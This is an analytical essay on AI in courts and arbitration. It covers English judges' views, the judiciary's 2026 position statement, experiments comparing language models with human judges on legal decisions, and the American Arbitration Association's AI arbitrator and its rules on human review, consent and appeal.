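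Sales thinks lawyers acquire judgement largely by doing dull work. Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026) quotes him describing a junior who reads 50 cases and slowly learns which ones matter, or who drafts a note and has a senior colleague criticise it in detail. If a machine takes over this work, firms save money now but later lack seniors who can tell whether the machine is wrong. Sales therefore thinks some lawyers may need to train without AI. He also expects a smaller and better-trained "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges to supervise the machines (Hilborne, *Sales*, 2026).

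Sales's fear is hard to reconcile with his openness to automating small disputes. Small disputes are good practice for a new judge, because they involve real people and conflicting evidence but a mistake does limited damage. A court that gave them all to a machine would have to train its expert cadre on something else. It would also have fewer people able to take the work back if the system failed. Volokh's mechanisms explain why the public might let automation spread, whereas a shortage of such people would make it hard to reverse even if the public wanted to. This is still a prediction, and Sales does not appear to have offered measurements to support it.

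The judiciary's official position is firmer than any of these speeches. In October 2026 it published a statement under Sir Colin Birss, its lead judge for AI. According to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case" or displace a judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it. A central steering group will have sole oversight of new tools. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) describes the approach as cautious but positive, with AI used to support judges' decisions.

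The rule as quoted makes no exception for parties who agree to a machine decision, although Vos expected such decisions to begin with them. That may matter because the statement comes from Birss, who was about to succeed Vos as Master of the Rolls and run civil justice. Legal Futures' *Vos* noted that Vos was due to retire that autumn, so his forecasts do not bind the courts. The retired Supreme Court justice Lord Sumption would go further than the rule. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports his view that AI can help to manage and summarise information but should never displace human judging.

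Requiring judges to review every output does not give them more time to do it, so Vos's problem of the 1,000 recommendations remains. In 2023 Birss became the first known judge to use ChatGPT for part of a judgment, and he explained that he had given it a task "which I knew the answer" to. Review was easy for him because he could have written the answer himself. Sales is concerned about a later generation of judges who would lack that ability, and the same rule would offer much less protection in their case.

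The rule could also take some work away from the courts. Lord Pentland can imagine a future in which people settle the vast majority of civil disputes outside the traditional courts, because another system is faster, cheaper and more predictable. Judges would then keep full control over fewer cases. Vos makes a similar argument for adopting AI, warning that a justice system people find irrelevant itself threatens the rule of law. Neither shows that people are leaving the courts yet. If they did leave, a record of what courts automate would miss much of the change.

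### What the courts use now

The tools in use are less advanced than those proposed in speeches. Briggs said in May 2026 that people still manage and judge cases in the civil courts, with "almost none" of the help coming from AI, though he thought this might soon change. The online money claims service, which began as a pilot for small claims in August 2017, moved claims from paper to a web page, but a judge still decides disputed claims.

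AI came closer to the judge's own work in *VP Evans v HMRC*, a 2025 tax case in which Judge McNall of the First-tier Tribunal stated that he had used AI to help produce his decision. He was deciding a procedural application on the papers, so he did not have to assess any witness's credibility. His use of AI was fairly modest. He used it mainly to summarise documents and said that he had weighed the arguments himself. Because he disclosed this, a party who suspected that a summary had left something out could compare it with the file. Briggs asks whether the rules should make such disclosure compulsory. Without it, a losing party would not know that AI had summarised the documents and so could not question the summary.

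The government also has wider plans for AI in the courts. In a speech in February 2026, the justice secretary, David Lammy, promised pilots of AI for judges and legal advisers in the magistrates' courts, as Computer Weekly's *Deputy prime minister vows to reform justice system with AI* reports. He also promised a trial of J-AI, an assistant for listing (deciding which case a court will hear and when). For the Crown Court, the government wants to test AI assistants that help with research and the analysis of case material. These will first run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from live cases, according to Babel's *Британія хоче запустити ШІ в Королівському суді, щоб пришвидшити розгляд справ*, a Ukrainian article based on Sky News reporting.

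| System | What the machine does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Online money claims | Takes the claim through an online process | Decides the dispute |
| J-AI (trial) | Picks out cases that may need action and helps with scheduling | Decides what happens in each case |
| Crown Court assistants (planned tests) | Help to research and analyse case material | Argues and decides the case |
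| *VP Evans v HMRC* | Summarised documents | Weighed the arguments and decided |

None of these systems decides who wins, though a listing tool may influence who waits longest. Summaries deserve closer attention. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired appeal judge who reviewed the criminal courts for the government, has suggested that judges could rely on AI summaries of witness statements when they make case management decisions. An omission would usually do less harm there than at trial, because these decisions are about how a case should proceed. But once reliable summaries exist, a busy judge has an obvious reason to want them for the trial as well.

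Lammy announced more than £50 million to continue digitising the county courts and more than £12 million in extra funding for the ministry's AI unit. Some of this spending would make later steps cheaper because, as with Volokh's street cameras, the expensive part of a machine court may already be in place by the time anyone proposes one. But the county courts need digital files anyway, and a judge can use them as easily as a machine can.

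In 2016 Briggs recommended a committee to work out rules for online courts in advance. Parliament did not pass the necessary law until 2022, and in the meantime the English courts introduced new systems under temporary "pilot" rules, which can override the ordinary ones and do not have to go before Parliament. One of these, for electronic filing, was written in a hurry and stayed in force for almost ten years. When Briggs spoke in May 2026, the committee had drafted rules but not issued final ones. Vos is probably right that replacing a judge would take an Act of Parliament, but this record suggests that new kinds of assistance could be introduced under pilot rules with very little public debate.

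## Whether a machine can synthesise case law: the argument and the experiments

Sir Geoffrey Vos has repeatedly used personal injury damages as an example of a decision that machines could take over. In his Edinburgh speech of April 2026, he cited a report by Le Club des Juristes, a French legal think tank, which recommended considering algorithmic systems for compensation claims. By his account of the report, working out an injury award is largely "a mechanical or algorithmic exercise" once the machine can consult every relevant recent decision.

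A judge who values injuries may remember a few dozen awards and look up several more, whereas a machine can search all the published ones in seconds and apply the same method to every claimant. It can also ignore irrelevant things that people find hard to ignore, such as how likeable the claimant is. Research that Wills cites in a paper on bias in legal decisions found that even the order of the evidence can influence how judges assess a criminal case. Predictable awards would also help people who never go to court, because both sides could settle at a figure they trusted.

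In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Volokh proposes testing a machine judge by its written opinions. If they persuade expert readers at least as well as human judges' opinions do, he would in principle accept the machine as a judge, however it produced them. He uses persuasiveness as the test because lawyers disagree about the right answers in hard cases, so there is no agreed answer to check the machine's against.

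### Valuing a broken wrist

A language model can write about case law using only its training, but a court would want it to work from actual decisions, so such a system usually starts with a search. One common method turns every text in a legal database into a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system converts the new case in the same way and fetches the texts whose numbers are closest. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, searched a library of more than 17,000 Chinese legal provisions this way. When the database holds past decisions, the model ranks the results, works out a rule from the best matches, compares their facts with those of the new case and writes reasons.

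The search makes the model less likely to invent a precedent but does not remove the risk. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier test of commercial research tools with built-in search, which found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent. Invented citations have also appeared in real rulings. A system can still go wrong when every citation is genuine.

In an invented example, a customer slips on a wet shop floor, breaks her wrist and takes 14 months to recover. The shop admits fault. The court has to decide how much to award for her pain and lost enjoyment of life, excluding lost wages. The search returns five past awards, all in today's prices.

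| Past case | Recovery time | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Broken wrist, shop assistant | 6 months | £5,000 |
| Broken wrist, retired teacher | 9 months | £6,500 |
| Broken wrist, office worker | 12 months | £8,000 |
| Broken wrist, gardener | 18 months | £11,000 |
| Broken jaw, bus driver who could barely speak | 12 months | £17,000 |

The bus driver's case ranks last because it concerns a different injury. The four wrist awards fit a pattern of £2,000 plus £500 for each month of recovery. For 14 months, this gives £2,000 + (14 × £500) = £9,000. The office worker's case is the closest precedent and gives the same figure, £8,000 plus £1,000 for the two extra months. The model can write a judgment that cites the office worker's case, explains the adjustment and awards £9,000. Few lawyers would object, although the model inferred the formula from the earlier awards and no court had stated it.

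Now suppose the customer is deaf and uses sign language. With one arm in a cast and then stiff for months, she could hardly hold a conversation. The office worker could talk normally throughout, so his £8,000 did not compensate for a loss like hers. A lawyer would "distinguish" his case, meaning they would show that it does not govern hers because the facts differ in a way that matters.

The bus driver's case is now the most useful of the five. He received £17,000 for 12 months, which is £9,000 more than the formula gives for a wrist over the same period. If all the extra was for lost speech, it comes to £750 a month, or £10,500 over 14 months, and the customer's award rises to £19,500. But some of it was surely for the pain of a broken jaw, and the old judgment may not record how much. Somebody therefore has to choose the award, because the precedents allow almost any figure between £9,000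 and £19,500.

The method can fail at several points before that choice arises. If the claim form asks only about the injury and the recovery time, the fact never enters the system. If the search looks for broken wrists, it may not return the bus driver's case. The formula gives sign language no weight, because none of the four people with wrist injuries used it. The model may also disregard the customer's deafness as an appeal to sympathy. This error is the most awkward for supporters of machine judges, because ignoring sympathy was supposed to be one of the machine's strengths. To do that well, a machine has to distinguish facts that only arouse sympathy from facts that change what the law requires.

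A good current model might well spot the problem if the file mentioned sign language and the search returned the right case, and a tired judge might miss it. Whoever made the error, Volokh's readers would struggle to catch it unless they read the file as well as the opinion, because the £9,000 judgment is clear, cites a real precedent and has correct arithmetic.

The answer may be to let a machine do some of these steps but not others. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper that tries to identify where in a court's workflow a high-performing model could operate without violating due process. John Howard, one of the paper's authors, works at the District of Columbia Court of Appeals.

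### Models and judges on the same cases

The best-known experiments reuse cases that researchers had already given to human judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The case came in four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. According to *AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech magazine Computertrends, the model received the facts, the legal materials and a summary of earlier decisions, and had to uphold or overturn the lower court's decision.

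Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's answers, but sympathy did not. Human judges were affected by sympathy rather than precedent, while law students in the same experiment behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model act more like a judge, but none worked. The sample of judges is rather small, because if each judge decided one version, only about eight saw each version. A Washington Post column, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, said the result shows either the fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom.

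In their second study, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a much drier question. A car accident has happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and a judge in another state must decide which of the two states' laws applies. A Wyoming judge follows a fixed rule and applies the law of the place where the accident happened. In South Dakota, a looser standard selects the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which on these facts was the state where both parties lived. Klerman and Spamann had already put the problem to 61 federal judges. According to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, they also varied which party seemed more sympathetic. That French article repeats the story that Estonia launched a robot judge in 2019, but its description of the experiment matches the other accounts.

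Computertrends gives the share of decisions that followed the law:

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The judges' result looks terrible, since they could have done about as well by tossing a coin. This may be partly because the study counts any departure from the law as an error. A passage that users quoted on Hacker News, a technology forum, concedes that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it allows. But the judges also went wrong under Wyoming's fixed rule, so some of their errors were presumably real mistakes. They did somewhat better under that rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

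A better objection, from a forum commenter, is that federal judges leave technical questions like this to their clerks and may not have worked through one themselves for decades. A fairer test would compare GPT-5 with a judge who has a clerk's memo. Another commenter wondered whether the original study was in GPT-5's training data. That is possible, but the study was presumably about as likely to be in GPT-4.1's training data, and GPT-4.1 scored only 50 per cent.

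Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party this time. So the two studies together show only that sympathy influenced some judges in a war crimes case, not that it influences judges generally.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are now well out of date, and the makers of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have released newer versions too. Newer models are not always better at case law, judging by the scores on Vals AI's *CaseLaw leaderboard*, an archived benchmark. Grok 4.3 led with 79 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 66 per cent, slightly below the much older GPT-4.1, which scored 70. GPT-5, which made no mistakes about the car accident, also scored 66. A perfect score on one narrow legal question is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on others.

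### Is a strict judge a better judge?

Posner and Saran describe the machine as a "formalist" judge, one who applies the legal rules strictly whatever she thinks of the result. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner noted that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. He and Saran argue that the apparent weakness of human judges is a strength, because people can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad decision. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), their summary of their first study, concludes that AI should support human judges without trying to replicate them entirely.

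A formalist would reply that judges should not depart from rules. Legislatures make the rules and answer to voters for them. They can change a bad rule for everyone, whereas a judge who quietly bends it helps only the person in front of her. The next person with the same problem may get a stricter judge. Discretion may also favour the rich. One Hacker News commenter pointed out that a wealthy defendant can pay a lawyer to argue for leniency, while a poorer one is more likely to have a public defender who tells him to plead guilty. A machine that applied the rule identically to both would at least remove that advantage. People would also know in advance what the rule required and could plan accordingly.

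This reply is strong where the law is a set of rules. Kieffaber (Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy, 2025) recalls how Garry Kasparov's defeat by the chess computer Deep Blue made people wonder whether everything is chess with a different number of squares and rules. Choosing between Kansas and Nebraska law under Wyoming's rule is fairly close to chess, and it is hard to see what a judge's discretion would add.

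Damages are different, because the law tells the court to compensate this particular claimant for what she lost. A judge who takes the customer's sign language into account is therefore following the law. Awarding everyone £500 a month would break it, even if a machine did so consistently, and a formalist should object to that machine as much as Posner does. The formalist reply is a defence of machines that follow the law, but it doesn't show that a machine which reproduces the pattern of past results does so.

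Consistency also changes the kind of mistakes a court makes. Judges may each make different mistakes, while a machine that fails to account for sign language will probably do so in every similar case. That is worse for deaf claimants, but it could also make the fault easier to correct. If somebody noticed it, the court could fix the system once and rerun all the affected cases.

### When the model has to write the judgment

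The Chicago experiments required little more than a choice between two answers. Poland's National Appeal Chamber sets a much harder test for prospective members. Despite its name, the chamber is the first body to hear disputes about public contracts. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to analyse a case and write a judgment.

Karp and colleagues entered GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, in the 2025 examination. The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part. They hallucinated, cited the wrong provisions and argued poorly. This was a surprise because the same systems had scored fairly well on past papers. According to Karp and colleagues, researchers in Brazil had found the same pattern in the national bar examination, where models passed the multiple-choice stage but wrote legal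 documents that specialists judged incomplete or incoherent.

These results are already becoming outdated. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance on the car accident case, but GPT-5 got it right every time, so a newer model might pass the Polish examination. Karp and colleagues' second finding, that models' marks for the written answers often differed from those of the official examiners, may last longer. Much of the research on machine judges uses this kind of automatic marking because human experts are slow and expensive.

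Chen and colleagues simulated civil trials for 100 real Chinese cases, with AI agents playing the judge, the claimant and the defendant through five stages. Another AI system, Kimi-K2.5, scored each resulting judgment against the real one. Simulating the trial, rather than writing a judgment straight from the facts, raised the overall score from 5.11 to 5.19 with one judge model and by about a third of a point with the two others.

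The automatic marker scored five aspects of each judgment, including who was liable, which law applied and whether the sums were right. The sums, the most relevant aspect here, scored lowest in every setting. In the main setting, the simulated trial scored 5.86 for allocating liability but 4.47 for the amounts, barely better than the 4.45 scored without a trial. If the automatic marking is reliable, the amount of an award was the hardest part for these models, although Vos thinks of it as the mechanical part. His claim depends on the machine having all the relevant past awards, and the simulation supplied statutes instead, so supplying those awards might narrow the gap.

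Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model summarise the earlier stages of the trial for the judge. Changing only the summariser cut the overall score from 5.47 to 5.00 across 30 cases. The experiment tests the problem in the menu case, where a summary settles the dispute by leaving out the telephone record.

Appeals seem harder still. In *AppellateGen*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched 7,351 Chinese first-instance judgments with the decisions on appeal. They gave models the original judgment and any new facts, and asked them to write the appeal judgment. In 67 per cent of the test cases, the best system correctly predicted whether the appeal court would affirm or reverse. Two models built for law were right in only 35 and 37 per cent of cases, well below most of the general models.

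The best system used four agents in sequence to identify the disputed issues, find the law, predict the result and write the judgment. Reasons written after the result may still be good, and human judges sometimes work this way too. But the writing agent would presumably have defended the opposite result just as fluently if the predicting agent had chosen it. Posner similarly said in his lecture that it is unclear whether the reasons a model gives actually produced its decision. This is a problem for Volokh's test, because a persuasive opinion is good evidence of sound judging only if its reasoning influenced the outcome.

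Suttle and Lillis (2026) argue in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that a judge should be open to persuasion but should not simply side with the most convincing advocate. To test AI judges on this, they designed an experiment around 15 appeals in which human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. AI advocates of varying quality wrote arguments for both sides, and AI judges read a selection and decided. If a judge's decision changes when only the quality of the advocates changes, the advocates' skill is determining at least some of the outcomes.

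Suttle and Lillis also looked at whether models respond to legal content or to style, and whether the order of the arguments affects the result. They found that models can seem more or less persuadable depending on whether one advocate or two argue the case, which is a reason not to rely on ordinary persuasion tests, where a single speaker tries to change the model's answer. Earlier research they review found that larger models, and models built to reason before answering, are harder to persuade. This could mean either that these models recognise weak arguments or that they resist strong ones too.

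If both sides in a small claims case write their arguments with chatbots, one may have a paid subscription and the other the free version. Human judges have always had to allow for one side being able to afford a better lawyer. Courts would need to check that a machine judge does the same, and repeat the check whenever they changed the model.

### What past decisions leave out

A machine could pass all these tests and still not judge well. Ehrlich describes accuracy, meaning finding the right rules and the facts that trigger them, as only one of several components of fairness, some of which conflict with each other. Even accuracy requires more than a complete set of published cases.

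Precedents sometimes conflict. Suppose one appeal court has held that an award for a hand injury already covers lost communication, and another of equal rank has held that it deserves a separate sum. A machine can find both decisions and count how many later judges followed each, but the count does not settle the matter, since ten judges may have followed the first decision only because no one told them about the second. If the law of precedent does not determine which should prevail, the judge has to choose and defend the choice. In his lecture, Posner compared close calls like this to a coin toss and wanted a person to do the tossing, "so we can argue about it". Leaving the choice to a machine might at least give everyone the same answer, but it would end the disagreement without anyone having shown which answer was better.

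Courts also change the law. In 1929 Scottish appeal judges rejected two claims over dead mice in bottles of ginger beer. Three years later the House of Lords considered a claim by May Donoghue, who said she had found a snail in hers. It held by three votes to two that a manufacturer can owe a duty of care to a consumer who did not buy from it directly. That ruling became the foundation of the modern law of negligence in Britain and many other countries. A machine that followed the closest precedent in 1931 would have rejected Donoghue's claim, and that result would have accurately reflected the existing decisions.

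Vos lists the development of legal principles among the reasons people will remain important to justice. But the human judges he would keep for final appeals can only change the law in the cases that reach them. If machines decide small claims according to past results, and few people pay to appeal over a few hundred pounds, senior judges may never learn that a rule has started to work badly.

Most of the experiments begin after a person has done the difficult work of establishing the facts. The new facts in *AppellateGen* came from the appeal court's own judgment, so human judges had already decided what was true. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, the judge model normally received facts that a real court had established. The outcome of a real claim over a wet floor may depend on whether the floor was wet, which case law cannot settle.

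Published decisions are also an unrepresentative sample of disputes, because most injury claims end in private settlements. An insurer that expects a deaf claimant with a broken wrist to win a large award has a good reason to settle privately before a court publishes a decision. If insurers do this regularly, the database will contain many office workers with broken wrists but very few sign language users, and a model trained on it will treat sign language as irrelevant to the award. Vos's condition that the machine should have access to every relevant court decision does not solve this, because settlements are not court decisions. The American Arbitration Association built an AI arbitrator from its own past awards, which courts lack, but it doesn't have access to private settlements either.

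Finally, the machine's own rulings can become part of the case law it learns from. Of the five awards in the wrist example, only the bus driver's departs from the £500-a-month formula. If a machine uses the formula to decide 95 more cases, and the court adds them to the database, the bus driver's award becomes one in a hundred. A model that later searches the database will find what looks like a settled practice with a single outlier, although 95 of the 100 decisions come from one inference. A Hacker News commenter compared the general process to making "a jpeg of a jpeg", in which each copy loses more detail.

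Human judges also follow one another, and a bad precedent can survive for decades. But they disagree in public, and when their awards for similar injuries range from £7,000 to £12,000, the next court can see that the question is open. If a machine made identical awards, courts would lose that sign even though nobody had settled the question.

This is how the slippery-slope argument could hold even if the money limit were never raised. Machine rulings in small cases could shape the awards in large ones, even if people still decided every large case, because judges or their research tools would search the same database. The effect would be weaker where, as is common, small-claims rulings go unpublished or carry no weight as precedents. Elsewhere, a court could label machine-made rulings and exclude them from the search, or send a random one in twenty small claims to a human judge so that the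 database keeps receiving new human decisions. Labelling would be difficult for rulings that a machine wrote and a judge signed, because the court would have to know how much of the decision was the judge's.

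## The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private arbitrator decide it instead of a court. The arbitrator's decision, called an award, binds them much as a judgment would, and a court will set it aside only on very narrow grounds, such as corruption or the arbitrator exceeding her powers.

Parties to an arbitration choose the procedure, so an arbitration service can introduce an AI arbitrator without new legislation. Vos (2026), in *AI in Arbitration*, is much less worried about parties who choose a machine's decision than about courts that impose one. The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit body, opened its "AI arbitrator" on 3 November 2025 for construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Both sides argue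 their case, unlike in Estonia's payment orders, and a human arbitrator signs every award.

The association built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. The association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025) reports that the training data were more than 1,500 construction awards, which experts supplemented with labelled examples. Two construction lawyers writing in Law360 (2025) put the number at about 1,400 cases, all decided on documents alone. The system also uses a library of structured prompts, so it presumably relies heavily on a general language model.

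### A claim for extra walls

In a hypothetical case, a drywall firm claims $40,000 from a general contractor for walls that were not in the original plans. The contractor replies that the contract requires a signed change order for extra work and that nobody signed one. The firm has an email in which the contractor's site manager told it to go ahead.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its product page, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, together give this sequence:

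1. The firm files online and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay.
2. The contractor has ten business days to accept the process. If it refuses, the firm gets its money back and the case goes to ordinary arbitration, provided the contract calls for that.
3. The firm, the contractor and then the firm again file their arguments and evidence, with ten business days for each round.
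4. The system extracts the claims and summarises the evidence and legal authorities. It also produces a case summary with a timeline and the key issues. Both sides can comment.
5. The system picks a human arbitrator from the association's list. Either side can object, for example on grounds of bias.
6. The system analyses the key issues and drafts an award with brief reasons.
7. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

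The fee alone would be more than the printer's 900-euro invoice, so this is not a small-claims system.

Step 4 helps guard against omissions like the missing telephone record in the menu case. The drywall firm would see that a summary had left out its email and could say so. But the parties never see the system's analysis of the issues or its draft award. If the draft gives the email no weight because a site manager cannot approve extra work, the firm gets no chance to point to the contract clause that allows him to.

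### What the human arbitrator has to read

The arbitrator can change anything in the draft award, including turning a loss for the drywall firm into a $40,000 award. The rules are much vaguer about what she must read. They require her to act diligently and in good faith, and they describe her as hearing and deciding the case, but the draft is the only document they expressly require her to review. They set no minimum review time and do not mention opening the exhibits. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* complained in March 2026 that the association had published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the submissions or the award.

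In practice she may do more. According to the association, she edits the list of key issues and comments on the system's analysis before any draft exists. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) also reports that she confirms the structure of the legal analysis before the system writes it. If she adds the question "Could the site manager waive the signature rule?" at this stage, the draft has to address it, whereas an arbitrator who first looks at the case when the draft is finished would have to notice that the question is missing.

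The $2,500 has to cover the arbitrator's time. If she received $1,500 of it and charged $500 an hour, her share would cover three hours. That may be plenty for a short contract and a few emails, but it isn't enough for a year of site records. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that arbitrators could become reviewers of a machine's output instead of independent decision-makers. It would take experiments to show how often reviewers catch a machine's errors, but the pricing suggests that the association expects a fairly quick review.

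The association insists that only the human arbitrator decides the case, but its rules have the parties consent to the system making a "preliminary decision". Both descriptions can be accurate. Whether the system helped with an award or made it will depend on what the arbitrator read before agreeing with the preliminary decision.

The first version of the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) gave the human arbitrator the job of reviewing, validating and finalising the preliminary decision. The February 2026 version adds "revising as needed", which slightly strengthens the human's formal role. The arbitrator could already rewrite the draft, so this mostly changes the emphasis.

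### What a party can do about a wrong award

Suppose the drywall firm loses because nobody signed a change order, and the award fails to apply a local rule that an email can be enough. The firm has ten business days to ask for a correction, and can ask only for corrections of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The arbitrator may not reopen the decision itself, and American courts generally don't overturn an award for an ordinary mistake of law.

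A party who loses before a human arbitrator is in the same position, but one who loses before the AI can also argue that the arbitrator did not really decide. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) notes that the New York Convention, the treaty under which countries enforce each other's arbitration awards, covers awards "made by arbitrators". A lawyer quoted in Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* expects losers to allege improper delegation. A similar argument has already reached an American court in *LaPaglia v. Valve*, which Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* describes as the first case on whether an arbitrator who uses AI to help draft a decision has outsourced his role.

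The argument is weaker against the association's system, because both sides have agreed to let a machine draft the award. It would also be very hard to prove. The lawyers in Law360 expect courts to look at whether the human exercised independent judgement. The best evidence would be a comparison between the draft and the final award, but the loser doesn't get to see the draft. By accepting the rules, the loser has also promised not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff as witnesses. The loser can ask for copies of case documents, but the association decides which are confidential.

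Parties who are uneasy about using an AI arbitrator can agree at the start that the award will only be advisory. This protects the loser but may be of little use to a winner who wants to be paid.

### Consent before and after a dispute

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) quotes the association's Ms Gitman as saying of the AI arbitrator that "no one can force you to do it". Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. A contractor who owes $40,000, like the café owner in the menu case, has little reason to want a quick decision.

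The rules have also become clearer about what happens when the contractor doesn't respond. One clause in the 2025 version, read on its own, let the timetable start once the contractor's deadline had passed, even without a reply. Under the 2026 version, the timetable starts only after the contractor agrees. Estonia's payment orders, by contrast, treat silence as acceptance.

A party can also consent long before a dispute, by signing a contract with an AI clause. The Law360 lawyers expect such clauses and suggest that some will let parties opt in or out when a case is filed. Consent means much less without that right, because if a large contractor puts the clause into its standard subcontract, the drywall firm must accept it or lose the job.

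It is unclear whether the firm could still refuse later. Under the rules, a case goes to ordinary arbitration if the respondent does not agree to the AI process, but the rules don't cover a respondent who has already promised in a contract to use it. Only the association may interpret the rules, and it could remove the uncertainty by accepting only consent that both sides give after the dispute has begun.

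The question will matter more if the system covers consumer and employment law, as the association eventually expects, according to Bloomberg Government. Companies write the contracts in these areas, customers and workers rarely negotiate them, and American courts generally enforce the arbitration clauses. An employer with hundreds of similar disputes would learn how the system tends to rule, but a dismissed worker with one case would not. The employer could also test its arguments beforehand with the association's Resolution Simulator, which applies the same analysis to one side's papers and produces a non-binding result. Lerner (2026), in *Arbitration*, a briefing from the law firm Dechert, already advises parties to organise their submissions "with AI readability in mind".

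Consent is even weaker when software makes the purchase. The National Law Review's *AAA Launches AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era* describes a protocol the association supports for recording the terms that software agents accept without a person reviewing them at the time. Those terms can include a preferred way of resolving disputes. The protocol preserves proof of what the agent accepted but does not determine whether the agreement is enforceable.

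### The comparison with eBay

Vos thinks widespread AI arbitration clauses are not at all far-fetched, and cites eBay as evidence. His account of eBay varies. In June 2026 he spoke of 60 million people a year, rather than 60 million disputes, and said that they "are content" for eBay to decide within 24 hours. He very much doubted that humans were making those decisions, but gave no source.

He has said elsewhere that 90 per cent of the disputes end without human intervention, but that figure, even if correct, does not show how many a program has judged. It could include disputes in which a buyer complains that a parcel never came and the seller clicks a button to refund her, so nobody decides anything. People's use of the process also does not show that they are content with it. A buyer who loses a dispute over a $15 phone case may be furious but decide that suing isn't worth the trouble.

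| | AI arbitrator | eBay |
|---|---|---|
| How the parties agree | They accept it for one case, or sign a clause in advance | They accept eBay's terms in order to trade there |
| Who decides | A human arbitrator, starting from a machine's draft | The parties themselves or eBay, mostly without staff on Vos's figures |
| How the winner gets paid | A court can enforce the award as a judgment | eBay can refund the buyer |
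| What the loser can do | Challenge the award on narrow grounds | Take the other side to court |

eBay's process seems to be more automated than the AAA's but less final. People may tolerate a quick and sometimes wrong answer about a phone case partly because it doesn't rule out any other remedy they would have used, whereas a binding award over $40,000 might. Vos himself says that AI arbitration will surely go wrong at some point and that the bigger question is what happens then.

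### The savings and the missing cases

The American Arbitration Association claims that its system is 20 to 25 per cent faster and 35 to 45 per cent cheaper than ordinary documents-only arbitration. In October 2025, before the launch, its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed savings of 20 to 25 per cent in time and at least 35 per cent in cost to "early testing". There was still no award by March 2026, so the figures cannot have come from completed cases.

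The association made another projection, telling Akin Gump that a typical case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40 to 50 per cent. The rules also fit poorly with this projection, because parties who use all their time need 40 business days, or eight weeks, to reach the feedback stage. The projection therefore works only if parties file early or the association starts counting later.

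The latest public count of awards, from March, is zero, and nobody outside the association appears to have evaluated the system. The association says it checks performance and looks for bias, but it has not published error rates, the share of drafts that arbitrators change or the number of awards that losing parties challenge. The share of changed drafts would be particularly useful and should be very easy to collect, since the platform holds both versions.

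### From construction to commercial disputes

In September 2025, before anyone could use the system, the American Arbitration Association promised to extend it to other industries, other types of dispute and higher-value claims. In mid-May 2026 Quinn Emanuel still described it as limited to construction, but the association now offers it for commercial cases too. These must still have two parties and no live witnesses. The rules set no money limit, so it is harder to tell whether the claims have become larger.

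The association did not need to rewrite its rules to admit commercial cases, because they already applied to every two-party dispute on its platform. It could widen the service by changing which cases it accepts. Estonia had to change its law to raise the limit for payment orders, whereas a private service can expand without putting the change before the public.

A shortage of suitable training data may slow the expansion more than the rules do. The Law360 lawyers called the collection of documents-only construction awards relatively unique and expected the association to have trouble finding similar ones. A system trained on construction disputes might give too much weight to a missing signature in a trade where people make their agreements by phone.

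The range of cases has therefore widened within about a year, while the human's formal role has stayed the same. ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian service, launched aiADR that August for "small dollar value disputes" and describes the human's role more narrowly. Its system makes the legal and factual findings and reaches a decision, and a human arbitrator then confirms that the reasoning is sound. If the system misread a drywall firm's email, the firm might still get an award based on sound reasoning from the wrong facts.

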